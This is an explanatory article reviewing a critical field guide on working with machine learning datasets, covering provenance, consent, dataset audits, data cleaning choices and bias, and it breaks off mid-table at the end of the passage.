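# A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets (Knowing Machines)

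## What the field guide is and how it is organised

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* is a practical handbook for people who work with collections of data that somebody else has put together. Sarah Ciston wrote it, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford edited it, and the research project Knowing Machines released it in February 2023. In machine learning, programmers have a program adjust itself to fit examples instead of writing out every rule themselves. The examples make up the dataset, and the saved result is the model. Errors and gaps in the examples can carry over into the model, and many datasets are far too large for anyone to check by hand.

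Knowing Machines is a research project on how people train machine learning systems to interpret the world. It focuses on training datasets and is sponsored by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California (USC) and the author of *Atlas of AI*, leads the project with Ananny, who teaches communication and journalism at USC, and the law professor Jason Schultz. Ciston was a doctoral student in media arts at USC when the guide came out, and had already built a chatbot that tries to explain feminism to online misogynists. Ciston has been a postdoctoral researcher at IT:U, an Austrian university, since October 2025, according to the university's biography.

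The guide is intended for students, journalists, artists, researchers and developers. Ciston lists nine situations in which they might want help. The first is making a model, and others include archiving datasets, teaching with them, and worrying about how a dataset describes their own community.

The guide's advice is for users of existing datasets, so it has little on designing a collection from scratch. For that, Ciston refers readers to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues for a standard document to accompany every dataset. The guide also doesn't cover how models work. Ciston puts loss functions, learning rates and fine-tuning out of scope, but holds that traces of a dataset stay in a model however people use it next. As a result, one of the nine people on the list, who works with a ready-trained model and may never see its dataset, gets less help than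 a reader would expect from the list.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a veterinary practice wants software that uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs. The table is an invented example, and Ciston defines its terms in part 3 of the guide.

| Animal | Weight (kg) | Ear length (cm) | Label | Measured at | Portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | cat | North clinic | training |
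| 2 | 22.0 | 11.0 | dog | North clinic | training |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | cat | South clinic | training |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.0 | dog | South clinic | training |
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.8 | cat | North clinic | validation |
| 6 | 9.5 | 9.0 | dog | South clinic | testing |

Each row is an instance, one item for the program to process. Weight and ear length are features, the attributes under analysis. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, and Ciston also uses the word for the answer a finished model gives. The place of measurement is metadata, or data about data. If someone suspects that the two clinics measure ears differently, it is the only column that could help them check.

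The last column assigns each row to the training, validation or testing data. Programmers fit the model to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and run the chosen version on the testing data at the end. Ciston likens the three to a student's study guide, practice tests and final exam. The testing data must be separate because programmers keep whichever version does best on the validation data, so a good score there is partly a result of that selection.

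Whoever made the table decided that weight mattered and coat did not, and that every animal would be labelled either a cat or a dog.

### Three premises

Ciston takes the argument behind that observation from other scholars. In *Data-Centric Biology*, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli treats data as a relational category, meaning that whether something counts as data depends on who uses it, how, and for what purpose. An email or a dancer's pose becomes data once somebody treats it as evidence. Ciston adds that the way data is collected limits its later use. Infrared cameras pointed at faces, for example, record heat but not eye colour.

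The second premise comes from the media scholar Yanni Loukissas, who argues in *All Data Are Local* that datasets stay tied to the places and people that produced them. He prefers to call them "data settings". Ciston illustrates this with a study by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza of the information European states collect about migrants. The states differed in how finely they divided categories such as education level and marital status, so the columns reflected how each state saw migrants as well as who the migrants were. The premise implies that users should look for people who know where the data came from, rather than treat the file as an authority on its own.

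Ciston supports the third, that no choice about a dataset is neutral, by quoting the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who wrote that a field that believes itself neutral builds systems that "sanctify the status quo". Ciston concludes that not taking a position on a dataset's ethics is also a position.

This last premise is a stronger claim than the other two. A reader can accept that data depend on their makers and settings but doubt that every use of a dataset favours somebody. Much of the guide would still be useful to that reader. Finding out who labelled the images, for example, is sound practice on technical grounds alone. But Ciston's advice to abandon a project that might add to an imbalance of power makes little sense to someone who thinks the tool is neutral. For the fuller argument, Ciston refers readers to Knowing Machines' *Reading list*, which covers only works on the datasets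 used for training and testing.

### Data subjects and data subjectees

The guide defines a data subject as any person or other being whose data has been gathered into a dataset, which includes the cats and dogs in the table. Ciston argues that data subjects remain connected to their data even after their names are removed. For people affected by a system, Ciston coined the term "data subjectee", admitting that it is "somewhat unwieldy". Examples include a passenger who must pass a facial detection system to board a flight and a pupil who takes a test under eye-tracking software. Neither has to appear in the training data. If a landlord used the clinic's model to enforce a ban on dogs, a tenant whose very large cat the model might mistake for a dog would be a data subjectee, even though the table has no record of the tenant or the cat.

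European data protection law uses the first term differently. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) explains that the data subject in that law is the individual to whom personal data relate, who has rights of access, erasure, objection and portability. This definition excludes animals but includes the passenger at the gate as soon as the system processes an image of their face, although Ciston would call that passenger a subjectee. The guide's vocabulary therefore needs translating before it is used in a legal discussion.

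Other writers had already used a second term alongside "data subject". Tomsett and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), sorted the people around a machine learning system by role, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applied their scheme to a bank loan. In that example, data-subjects are the past applicants whose repayment records trained the system, and decision-subjects are the people whose applications the bank is now deciding. Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna proposed "model subject" in a 2022 paper that Ciston cites in an endnote. Ciston's "subjectee" is broader than "decision-subject" or "model subject" because it includes people whom a dataset affects only indirectly, much like the "indirect stakeholders" described by the design researchers Batya Friedman and David Hendry. It is also somewhat less precise, since it is hard to say who is not a subjectee of a dataset behind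 a widely used product. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) keeps to the narrower idea, using Khan and Hanna's term for a job applicant whose application a model screens, and notes that the same person may also be a data subject.

Data subjects and the people a model affects have different powers. Data subjects may have a right to demand deletion, if they know about the dataset. *Interpretable to Whom?* points out that even then, a neural network's behaviour will not change until someone retrains it. People who are affected by a model but are not in its training data have no record to withdraw. Connected by Data thought this gap serious enough to commission a law firm, AWO, to examine what remedies British law offers such people in three scenarios, one of which involves a police force's use of historical crime data.

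### Eight parts and three stages

The guide has eight numbered parts. The first defines data and datasets. Part 2 gives seven reasons for working critically, each with a task. Several of the reasons appeal to self-interest, such as reducing exposure to legal liability and meeting the rising demands of conferences and journals. Part 3 is the glossary. Part 4 sorts datasets by medium and by method, separating supervised learning, which needs labels, from unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns without them. Part 5 covers the changes users make to a dataset before training, such as filling gaps and merging categories. Part 6 sets out the dataset lifecycle, part 7 collects cautions about harm and bias, and part 8 is a short conclusion.

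Four projects in part 4 show how broadly Ciston understands the use of a dataset. Researchers at Google's DeepMind trained a neural network on an archive of 178,551 ancient inscriptions to complete and date damaged texts. Journalists at Armando.info, working with *El País* and Earthrise Media, combined satellite images with field reports to find hidden runways and illegal mining in the Amazon. The sound artist Pedro Oliveira studied the accent-recognition software that Germany's migration office uses on asylum seekers, traced it to two collections of Arabic telephone calls that were probably its source, and turned the material into performances. Activists investigating war crimes in Syria had too few pictures of cluster munitions to train a model, so the group VFRAME generated 10,000 artificial ones for a search through 350,000 hours of video. Ciston presents all four as uses of pre-existing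 datasets, but the Syrian case fits that description badly because the team had to make its training images, although the video already existed.

Part 6 is the core. It divides the work into three stages, and each has a question for its title:

- Origins: "What is your dataset's story?" Here the user chooses a dataset, after looking into who made it, how, and with whose consent.
- Usage: "What is the story you will tell with your dataset?" This stage covers the project's aims, the processing of the data and the harm the project could do.
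- Stewardship: "What story will this dataset keep telling?" The user shares and documents the results, keeps watch on the original, and plans for the day when someone must withdraw the data.

Ciston lists more detailed questions under each title, followed by advice that often includes when to stop or look for another dataset.

These stages follow a user's work with a dataset, which begins after collection and labelling, so the guide treats those steps mainly as things to investigate. The order of the stages is loose, because consent comes up in all three and Ciston writes that stewardship, the third stage, lasts the whole lifecycle. A user who creates a derivative dataset by changing an existing one becomes a maker, and Ciston sends that person back to the questions under origins, this time to supply the answers.

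### Why a field guide, and why a spreadsheet

Ciston chose the field guide form for its practical use, such as helping a birdwatcher confirm a sighting or warning a hiker about the trail, and because it links looking after data with looking after an environment. Ciston also warns that naturalists' field guides teach people to see the world in fixed kinds, and that they draw on the same troubled history of classification as many machine learning tasks. Ciston therefore asks readers to treat any classification scheme critically, which must include the guide's own glossary and three stages.

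Vladan Joler and Olivia Solis designed the guide, which was produced entirely inside a spreadsheet, in the tradition of early internet art, because spreadsheets are used so much in making datasets. The web version shows the text among lettered columns and more than 1,700 numbered rows. The PDF is easier to read at length.

### Using the guide today

Some of the guide's cross-references and citations are wrong. The introduction swaps the numbers of part 4, on types of dataset, and part 5, on transformations. References to 7.2.2 and 7.2.3 point to headings that do not exist, and the relevant passages, on labelling and on withdrawn datasets, are in the running text of 7.2. The Kalluri quotation in part 2 cites reference 23, a page by Yolanda Gil on teaching data science, instead of reference 84. An endnote attributes a paper by L. Poirier to Nanna Bonde Thylstrup.

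The worst fault is in section 7.3, where Ciston recommends awareness first and action second. The PDF cuts off the advice on awareness mid-sentence, and the web page replaces it with the definition of data subjects.

The guide's age shows mainly in its examples. The introduction's examples include a designer building a chatbot on GPT-3 and an artist experimenting with DALL-E 2, both long since overtaken by later models. Ciston hoped the guide would be "a living document", but neither version appears to have been revised. The copy posted to the preprint server arXiv in January 2025 keeps the February 2023 citation, and the web page still had the old examples in September 2025. Ciston has since worked on other projects. A project page at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, *Unsupervised Pleasures*, lists tutorials on critical AI from 2024 and a 2026 paper on the language of AI harms.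 The guide recommends five repositories for finding and sharing datasets (Hugging Face, Kaggle, Papers with Code, the Registry of Research Data Repositories and Zenodo). This list also dates from 2023, so readers should confirm that each repository is still running before relying on it.

Few responses to the guide have turned up. The data visualisation site FlowingData ran a short notice in the month of release, mostly quoting the guide and giving it "plus points" for the spreadsheet. The design community AIxDESIGN included it in a resource library. A course in critical AI whose 2025 schedule is on the CUNY Graduate Center's site assigns a different Knowing Machines work, *Models All the Way Down* by Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp, and no syllabus that assigns the guide itself has turned up. USC Libraries' *Inclusive and Responsible Dataset Usage* offers very similar checks for readers who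 have five minutes, including whether anyone has withdrawn the dataset and what to do if a person asks for removal. Ciston thanks a USC Libraries project for inspiration, but the library's page does not mention the guide, so either may have influenced the other.

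## Choosing a dataset: provenance, consent and audits

The origins stage of *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* lists questions to ask before choosing a dataset. Ciston says the answers are often in the datasheet or the research paper that introduced the dataset, but warns that some datasets have no datasheet and many datasheets are incomplete. The table lists the questions in the guide's order.

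| Question | What the guide says to do about a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who made it, who paid, and why? | If their aims differ much from the project's, think through the effects on people and results, look at alternatives, and write down the reason for the choice |
| How did the makers collect and label it? | If the information is missing or the methods don't suit the project, consider another dataset |
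| What processing has it already had? | Trace a sample or compilation back to its sources, and look for the original version or a description of the changes |
| What does it contain, and where are the gaps? | Compare it with similar datasets, ask colleagues, and record any concerns even if the project goes elsewhere |
| How old is it, and have its makers withdrawn it? | Find another dataset or a corrected version, or revise it, knowing that its structure may still be at fault |
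| Who is in it, and who is missing? | Consult the communities concerned, find another dataset, or "just don't build it" |
| Did the people in it consent, and is their anonymity protected? | Find another dataset, or don't build it |
| Is access legal and ethical? | Check the licence and terms at the start, in the middle and before publication |

Ciston mostly asks users to "consider" another dataset or says they "may" need one. Ciston says "you will need to find" another in only three cases: when the dataset is no longer valid, when consent is missing, and when the use puts people's anonymity at risk. In the first case, Ciston allows that a user might repair the data instead. Ciston never says what to do if a user lacks legal access, though presumably the project stops there. Withdrawal, consent and licence come fifth, seventh and eighth on the list, but a user with little time would do better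 to check them first, since each can rule out a dataset in an afternoon.

Ciston wants users to respect the spirit of a dataset's licence terms as well as the letter. This can be difficult with a dataset like DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, CommonPool's makers intend it for academic research and don't condone its use in deployed models, yet they released it under a licence that allows commercial use. That licence covers only the table of web addresses and captions, and the images belong to other people. A company could therefore comply with the licence when training a product on CommonPool and still go against the spirit of the terms.

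### Tracing provenance: the accent software

The guide best illustrates provenance work with the accent-recognition software of Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. The office has used it since 2017 to help check where asylum seekers come from when their papers are missing or doubtful. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains that the applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with its models of each dialect and returns percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The human experts the office has commissioned since 1998 work from thirty-minute interviews, according to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag.

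The office did not disclose its training data. Ciston writes that Pedro Oliveira identified two collections of telephone calls from the University of Pennsylvania, CALLFRIEND and CALLHOME, as the probable source, but doesn't explain how he traced them. Later articles from AlgorithmWatch (*The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*) and Verfassungsblog support him on the supplier, naming the university's Linguistic Data Consortium as the source of most of the training data. Verfassungsblog adds that the office used its own data and a small amount from a company called Clickworker.

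Ciston was right to write "probable", since neither article names the two collections and they cannot be all of the training data. The versions in the guide's references, dated 1996 and 1997, contain Egyptian Arabic, but the software distinguishes five Arabic dialects.

Knowing the supplier is enough to raise some useful questions. Oliveira argues in *The Timbral Matter of Voice and the Right to Opacity* (Akademie Schloss Solitude) that any accent database fixes one way of speaking at one time and in one political situation. Verfassungsblog reports that the office last checked its training data properly in 2023 and has bought no new data from outside. People who come from border regions or have lived in several countries may not match any dialect on file. Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably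 pretty much hopeless", though he also said he was no expert on those languages. The office stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

According to the guide, the software had an error rate of 20% and the office had used it 9,883 times. If that rate held throughout, about 2,000 results were wrong. Ciston dates these figures to 2019, but the article cited for them appeared in August 2018. The office now gives a recognition rate of "up to 85%", which means at least 15% of results are wrong. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the system in 2024, but Verfassungsblog found no published results and no date for their publication.

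This much missing information is a reason to consider another dataset, according to the guide's second question. The origins questions help people who select data, but not the asylum seeker, who didn't choose the dataset and can't replace it. People in that position depend on disclosure, and in this case it took journalists, an artist, a member of parliament and a freedom of information request to get most of it.

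### The consent rule

Under Ciston's four-part test for consent, the people in the dataset must have understood what they were agreeing to, agreed freely and kept the right to withdraw, and their agreement must extend to the new project. Terms of service are not enough to meet this test. The duty continues once work begins, and at the usage stage Ciston asks whether data subjects know the risks of this particular use, can check what has happened to their data, and have instructions for withdrawing.

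Ciston also tells users to reject a dataset if their project could expose people whose anonymity the dataset's makers had protected. Ciston adds that there is "no such thing" as anonymising identifying data, because others can combine it with further sources and identify the people in it. European data protection law does recognise anonymous data, although regulators set a very strict standard for it.

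The two demands are hard to meet together, a problem the guide doesn't discuss. The keeper of a dataset can delete somebody's record only if they know which record it is, so removing names more thoroughly makes withdrawals harder to honour. Users who take the rule seriously should therefore ask the makers whether they hold a separate key that links records to people, and who has access to it. They will probably also have to contact data subjects through the makers, since downloaded files rarely include addresses.

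### Consent and the scraped web

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) lists similar questions for dataset makers, including whether people were notified, what exactly they agreed to, and how they can revoke their consent. But the paper acknowledges that many datasets come from websites or social media, with no way of requesting consent. A maker can answer "no" to every consent question and still have a complete datasheet, though under Ciston's rule a user who saw those answers would choose a different dataset.

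The rule would exclude many datasets. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. They scored generously, giving credit for consent if the documentation mentioned any one of nine points about it. Even so, the documentation of scraped datasets and of those derived from earlier collections almost never mentioned consent or privacy. Datasets supplied by volunteers, paid workers or laboratory participants scored better, but most datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings are scraped. Missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody consented, but Ciston still counts it as a failure.

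The strongest argument for the rule is that people put things online for reasons unrelated to machine learning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes a caption in CommonPool that names a high school student at a queer event. It came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied the photo. Opting out is a poor substitute, because people must first discover that they are in the dataset. One person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. When everyone involved can blame someone else, a user's refusal to use the dataset is one of the few checks left.

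Website owners can also signal refusal, most often through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. CommonPool's addresses come from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, and many sites began to refuse AI crawlers only in 2023. The makers released the addresses rather than the images, so each user's computer has to download the images again. The download tool ignores robots.txt, although by default it skips individual images marked with a refusal. When the auditors ran it on 12.8 million addresses in April 2025, 21.4% of the downloads failed. The server denied permission in 19% of those failures, or about half a million cases.

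So anyone who downloads CommonPool is collecting data, and can't assume the makers dealt with consent years ago. The signals are limited, however, because they come from site owners, who may be worried about copyright or server costs and don't speak for the person in the photograph.

One argument that the rule is unworkable is that nobody can write to everyone in billions of images, most of whom aren't named in the captions. Some privacy scholars distrust consent for a different reason. Daniel Solove, whom *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* cites at length, argues that people face too many notices and too many hidden inferences to choose sensibly. This suggests that the law should put duties on collectors instead of leaving individuals to protect themselves.

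The rule would also prevent people from investigating datasets. Read literally, it would forbid both the CommonPool audit, in which auditors downloaded millions of strangers' pictures without asking them, and Knowing Machines' own investigation of LAION-5B. It would also stop readers who are worried about how a dataset describes their community from opening the file, even though Ciston wrote the guide partly for them.

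This last objection holds for inspecting a dataset but not for training on it. Auditors can keep the images on a secure server, publish only counts and disguise their examples, as the CommonPool team did. Someone who releases a model has much less control, since image generators can sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data almost exactly. The rule therefore works best when applied to building systems. That still leaves almost no web-scale dataset to train on, which Ciston accepts, saying that "just don't build it" is always a valid option. For speech, at least, there are large alternatives to scraping, such as Common Voice, to which volunteers have given more than 30,000 hours of recordings by Hutiri and colleagues' count.

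### How to audit a dataset

The guide asks whether the user can audit the dataset, or whether someone else already has. It doesn't explain how to do an audit, and notes that no standard method exists. Documentation can't replace an audit because, as Gebru and colleagues say, a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

A user can begin with a random sample. Suppose someone decides what counts as a bad item, draws 3,000 items at random from the whole dataset, checks each one and finds nothing. If the true share of bad items is *p*, the chance that a single item is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 3,000 are fine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

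(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The user can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, a limit estimated by dividing three by the number of items checked. In a dataset of 5 billion items, that could still mean up to 5 million items.

| Items checked, none bad | True rate is below about | Bad items still possible in 5 billion | Time at one second each |
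|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 million | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 million | 50 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500,000 | 8 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5,000 | 104 eight-hour days |

The calculation assumes a random sample, and the first 3,000 rows of a file are not one. It also assumes that the checker spots every bad item. If the checker misses half of them, the check shows only that the rate is below 0.2%. Dead links can also bias the sample, because the pictures that still load may differ from those that don't.

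Random samples are weakest on rare items, and some of the worst problems are rare. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which holds about 5.8 billion image-caption pairs. If there were exactly 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about one chance in 2,000 of including any. For a 95% chance of meeting a single one, somebody would have to look at 17 million pictures, which at one per second is more than two years of full-time work. (Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so ordinary users should rely on published findings and not go looking.)

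Small groups disappear from random samples in the same way. According to figures in Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*, roughly 2 million captions in LAION-5B are labeled Swahili, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about one.

Users therefore need targeted searches too. They can search for caption words, particular websites, or whatever a detection program flags, and then check the hits by hand. A targeted search can't show that a dataset is free of problems, because it finds only what somebody thought to look for. Browsing without a plan is still useful. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) note in *Data and its (dis)contents* that researchers found some of the most disturbing material by combing through datasets manually. After one such examination, the makers of TinyImages withdrew the whole dataset.

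### Two audits of web-scale datasets

The CommonPool audit combined the two methods by running targeted searches inside a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items. To find CVs, the auditors searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,770 hits, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and fake documents left 805. The auditors then looked each person up online and kept only those whose profile or press coverage matched the CV on at least three details, which left 168. Scaling up from the sample, they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs.

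That range is a minimum, because the search worked mainly in English and many real people have no public profile to match. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Other searches found passports, driving licences, and credit cards with their security codes. The hand checks were essential because the detection software often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers.

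The same team tested CommonPool's main privacy measure, a program that detects faces so that the download tool can blur them. They ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which only the second program detected a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. Scaled to the full dataset, this suggests that the tool leaves faces unblurred in between 100 and 119 million images. Most of the faces are small and hard to recognise, but some are clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

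Buschek and Thorp studied how LAION-5B was put together, because viewing every image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. The dataset's makers collected images that had ALT text, the hidden description that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. They then used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each text matched its image, and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold of between 0.26 and 0.28, depending on the language. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset.

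This kind of audit answers the guide's question about earlier processing and explains oddities that a sample would only reveal. About 140 million pairs come from the shopping platform Shopify, where sellers often write ALT text to rank higher in search results, so many captions describe what a shop hopes to sell. More than 34 million captions are labelled Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, because the language-detection program misclassified text that was mostly English. The audit can't go further back than CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. Nobody outside the company can therefore say what shaped the scores that determined LAION-5B's contents.

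## Preparing and using the data: cleaning choices and bias

In part 5 of *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston argues that no dataset is ready to use "off the shelf". Users have to deal with gaps, put numbers on a common scale and decide which columns matter. Each step of this work, often called cleaning, can change what the data mean. The table lists six of these steps and what Ciston advises for each.

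| Step | How it can change the meaning | What Ciston advises |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or filling missing values | A blank may mean that an answer was unavailable, or that nobody ever asked | Find out whether the gaps fall mainly in some groups, ask data subjects about them, and compare treatments |
| Removing outliers and duplicates | Whoever removes them decides what is normal | Remember that an outlier may be accurate and important |
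| Binning (grouping values into ranges) | The choice of ranges can skew results | Document the change and supply the original data too |
| Normalising (using one scale or format) | In lower case, the acronym WHO becomes "who"; a cropped photo loses its surroundings | Consider what context the step removes |
| Tokenising (cutting text into units) | What counts as a word varies between languages | Use a method that suits the language |
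| Selecting and combining features | Merged categories can hide people who belong to several | Ask whether splitting the categories would tell a different story, and whom the choice affects |

Ciston suggests a test that users can run for missing values but offers only a reminder about outliers, which makes the advice on outliers harder to follow. The reminder is still useful. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One described quality filters that threw out African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English".

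Binning can matter just as much. The Adult dataset, often used to test models for fairness, divides people in 1994 US census records by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. According to *Retiring Adult* (2021), that threshold fell at the 76th percentile of all incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so only about one woman in nine counts as a high earner. The study used actual incomes to rebuild the dataset and moved the threshold. Making a model treat groups equally reduced its accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000, close to the median, than near $50,000. Anyone with only the original bins would have underestimated that loss, which is a good reason to follow Ciston's advice and keep the unbinned data.

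### Missing incomes: a worked example

An invented survey of 1,000 households illustrates the choice between removing incomplete records and filling their gaps. The 200 rural households have a mean income of 20,000 and the 800 urban ones a mean of 40,000, so the true overall mean is 36,000. Income is missing for 80 rural and 20 urban households, at random within each group.

If the user drops the incomplete rows, 120 rural and 780 urban households remain:

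(120 × 20,000 + 780 × 40,000) / 900 ≈ 37,300

If the user fills the gaps with that mean instead, the rural households appear richer than they are:

(120 × 20,000 + 80 × 37,300) / 200 ≈ 26,900

| Treatment | Rural share | Rural mean | Urban mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 20% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Drop incomplete rows | 13.3% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 37,300 |
| Fill with the overall mean | 20% | 26,900 | 39,900 | 37,300 |
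| Fill with each group's mean | 20% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 36,000 |

Dropping rows with missing incomes leaves too few rural households, and filling them with the overall mean shrinks the income gap between urban and rural households by about a third. Filling them with each group's mean corrects both the rural mean and the overall mean, but it gives 80 rural households the same income and so understates how much rural incomes vary.

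But filling by group works only because the gaps are random within each group. Suppose the 80 rural households that didn't answer were the poorest, with a mean income of 10,000. The 120 that answered would then average about 26,700. Filling by group would give a rural mean of 26,700 and an overall mean of 37,300, almost the same wrong answers as filling with the overall mean. Users couldn't detect the mistake from the file, because the incomes they would need are the missing ones. This is why Ciston tells users to ask why data are missing, and to consider asking the data subjects. Filling by group is reasonable if floods kept the interviewers away from some villages at random, but not if poor families preferred not to answer.

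Statisticians call the original case "missing at random" because the chance of a gap depends only on something the survey recorded, namely whether a household is rural. They call the second case "missing not at random" because the chance of a gap depends on the missing income itself. In a third pattern, "missing completely at random", the gaps are unrelated to any of the data.

One experiment seems to contradict the example. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, deleted values from three complete datasets, on credit, income and re-arrest, using each of the three patterns. They either dropped the incomplete rows or filled the gaps in one of three ways, and trained four kinds of model on the resulting data. Their fairness measures compared how often two groups received favourable predictions,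 overall and among people with the same actual outcome. Dropping rows produced the fairest models on average, while filling gaps with the most common value, or with values from similar records, produced the least fair. The reason for the gaps mostly made no significant difference.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a model can treat two groups alike even if its data give the wrong rural income. A journalist reporting that income needs to know why the values are missing. For someone building a model, Bhatti and colleagues' results support Ciston's other suggestion, to compare ways of handling missing values. The results don't justify always dropping rows, since the effect of each method often depended on the type of model.

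Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, take the comparison much further with a method called multiverse analysis. The user lists every choice made along the way, builds a model for each combination of choices, and scores every model. In a study of public health insurance in the United States, nine choices, including whether to bin age, whether to leave out race as a feature, and whether to drop the smallest racial groups, produced 61,440 combinations. A small project could compare a handful. It should report every result, however, because Simson and colleagues also found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it, which would let someone pick a flattering score.

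### Using a dataset for a new purpose

Ciston warns that people treat datasets as general-purpose tools when many suit only their original purpose. Users with a different aim should check their changes against the makers' guidelines, ask what effects the makers couldn't have foreseen, and involve any communities the new use affects. Users also need consent that covers the new use.

Paullada and colleagues describe an extreme case, drawing on work by the historian Joanna Radin. The US National Institutes of Health collected diabetes data from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous people in the Gila River community, whom researchers had studied intensively. The records became the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which programmers have used thousands of times as a practice exercise, often for work unrelated to diabetes. The research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community.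 The data may be perfectly good for practice, so checking them for errors would not have exposed the problem of who benefits from them.

### Synthetic images of cluster munitions

Sometimes the data a project needs barely exist. VFRAME had to generate pictures of Syrian cluster munitions, showing both the weapon and its blast sites. A model trained on these pictures picks out videos likely to show the munitions from the Syrian Archive, which belongs to the human rights group Mnemonic, and people check the results. Harvey, Evans and LaPlace report in *VFRAME* that a 2022 pilot found one type of cluster bomb, the RBK-250, in over 1,000 of the archive's more than 3 million videos.

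That is about one video in 3,000. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, reviewers would have about 30,000 false alarms to discard, so the human check is essential. In a related trial with British-made cluster munitions, the innovation foundation Nesta found that experts still had to verify the results.

A later VFRAME project shows why artificial images suit this task. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes a detector for a submunition common in the war in Ukraine. The team took about 200 photographs of a real one without its explosive, built a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre, and rendered over 10,000 scenes with different lighting, dirt and damage. They tested the detector on photographs of real munitions and 3D-printed replicas, because testing only on rendered images gives misleadingly good results. The detector found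 2,076 of 2,099 examples and raised 63 false alarms. Only 44 of those examples came from social media, though, so the score is weak evidence of how the detector would do on the footage investigators search.

Ciston recommends synthetic data only for gaps "that don't involve human subjects". The guide gives little explanation, but the munitions example suggests a reason. Munitions of one type share a design, so a single specimen is enough to model the rest. No single person can represent a community in that way, and a programmer who invented its missing members would have to rely on existing assumptions about them. A curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed similarly objected that synthetic data come from "the same underlying data distribution" as the data they supplement.

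The limit is hard to apply consistently. Filling in a rural household's income also invents data about people, and Ciston doesn't rule that out.

### Why Ciston thinks bias is built in

Part 7 of the guide distinguishes allocative harm, where a system helps to deny people resources such as loans, from representational harm, where it misrepresents a community. Paullada and colleagues mention that, in a dataset for detecting toxic comments, words for queer identities appeared disproportionately in the examples labelled toxic. A model that learned this link would misrepresent queer people.

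Ciston argues that nobody can remove bias completely from a dataset, because it comes from classification itself. Somebody has to draw the boundaries between categories of people, and a model then applies that person's view to everyone.

Ciston supports this with research by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, who studied outsourced data work over several years. They found that most labelling tasks gave workers an either-or choice between categories that reflected the client's worldview, and encouraged them to "ignore ambiguity altogether". This can produce absurd labels. Paullada and colleagues describe images labelled "man" in which the person is too small for anyone to tell their gender. Dataset makers rarely present such labels as one point of view among several. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, examined the documentation of 113 computer vision datasets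 and found that the makers valued impartiality over describing their own position.

Combining several workers' answers can hide ambiguity too. If three out of five workers call a comment offensive, majority voting gives it the same label as if all five had. The dataset's makers could fix this part of the problem by publishing all five votes.

Ciston also distrusts "de-biasing" because people don't agree on what bias is. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed almost 150 papers on bias and found that researchers struggled to agree on a definition, or to explain how biased systems were harmful and to whom. Ciston describes these as papers on machine learning, but the survey's title shows that it covered only language processing, so its findings may not hold for work on images or loan records.

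Finally, Ciston lists four common pitfalls identified by Paullada and colleagues. Better data would help with some of them more than others.

| Pitfall | Example | Would better data help? |
|---|---|---|
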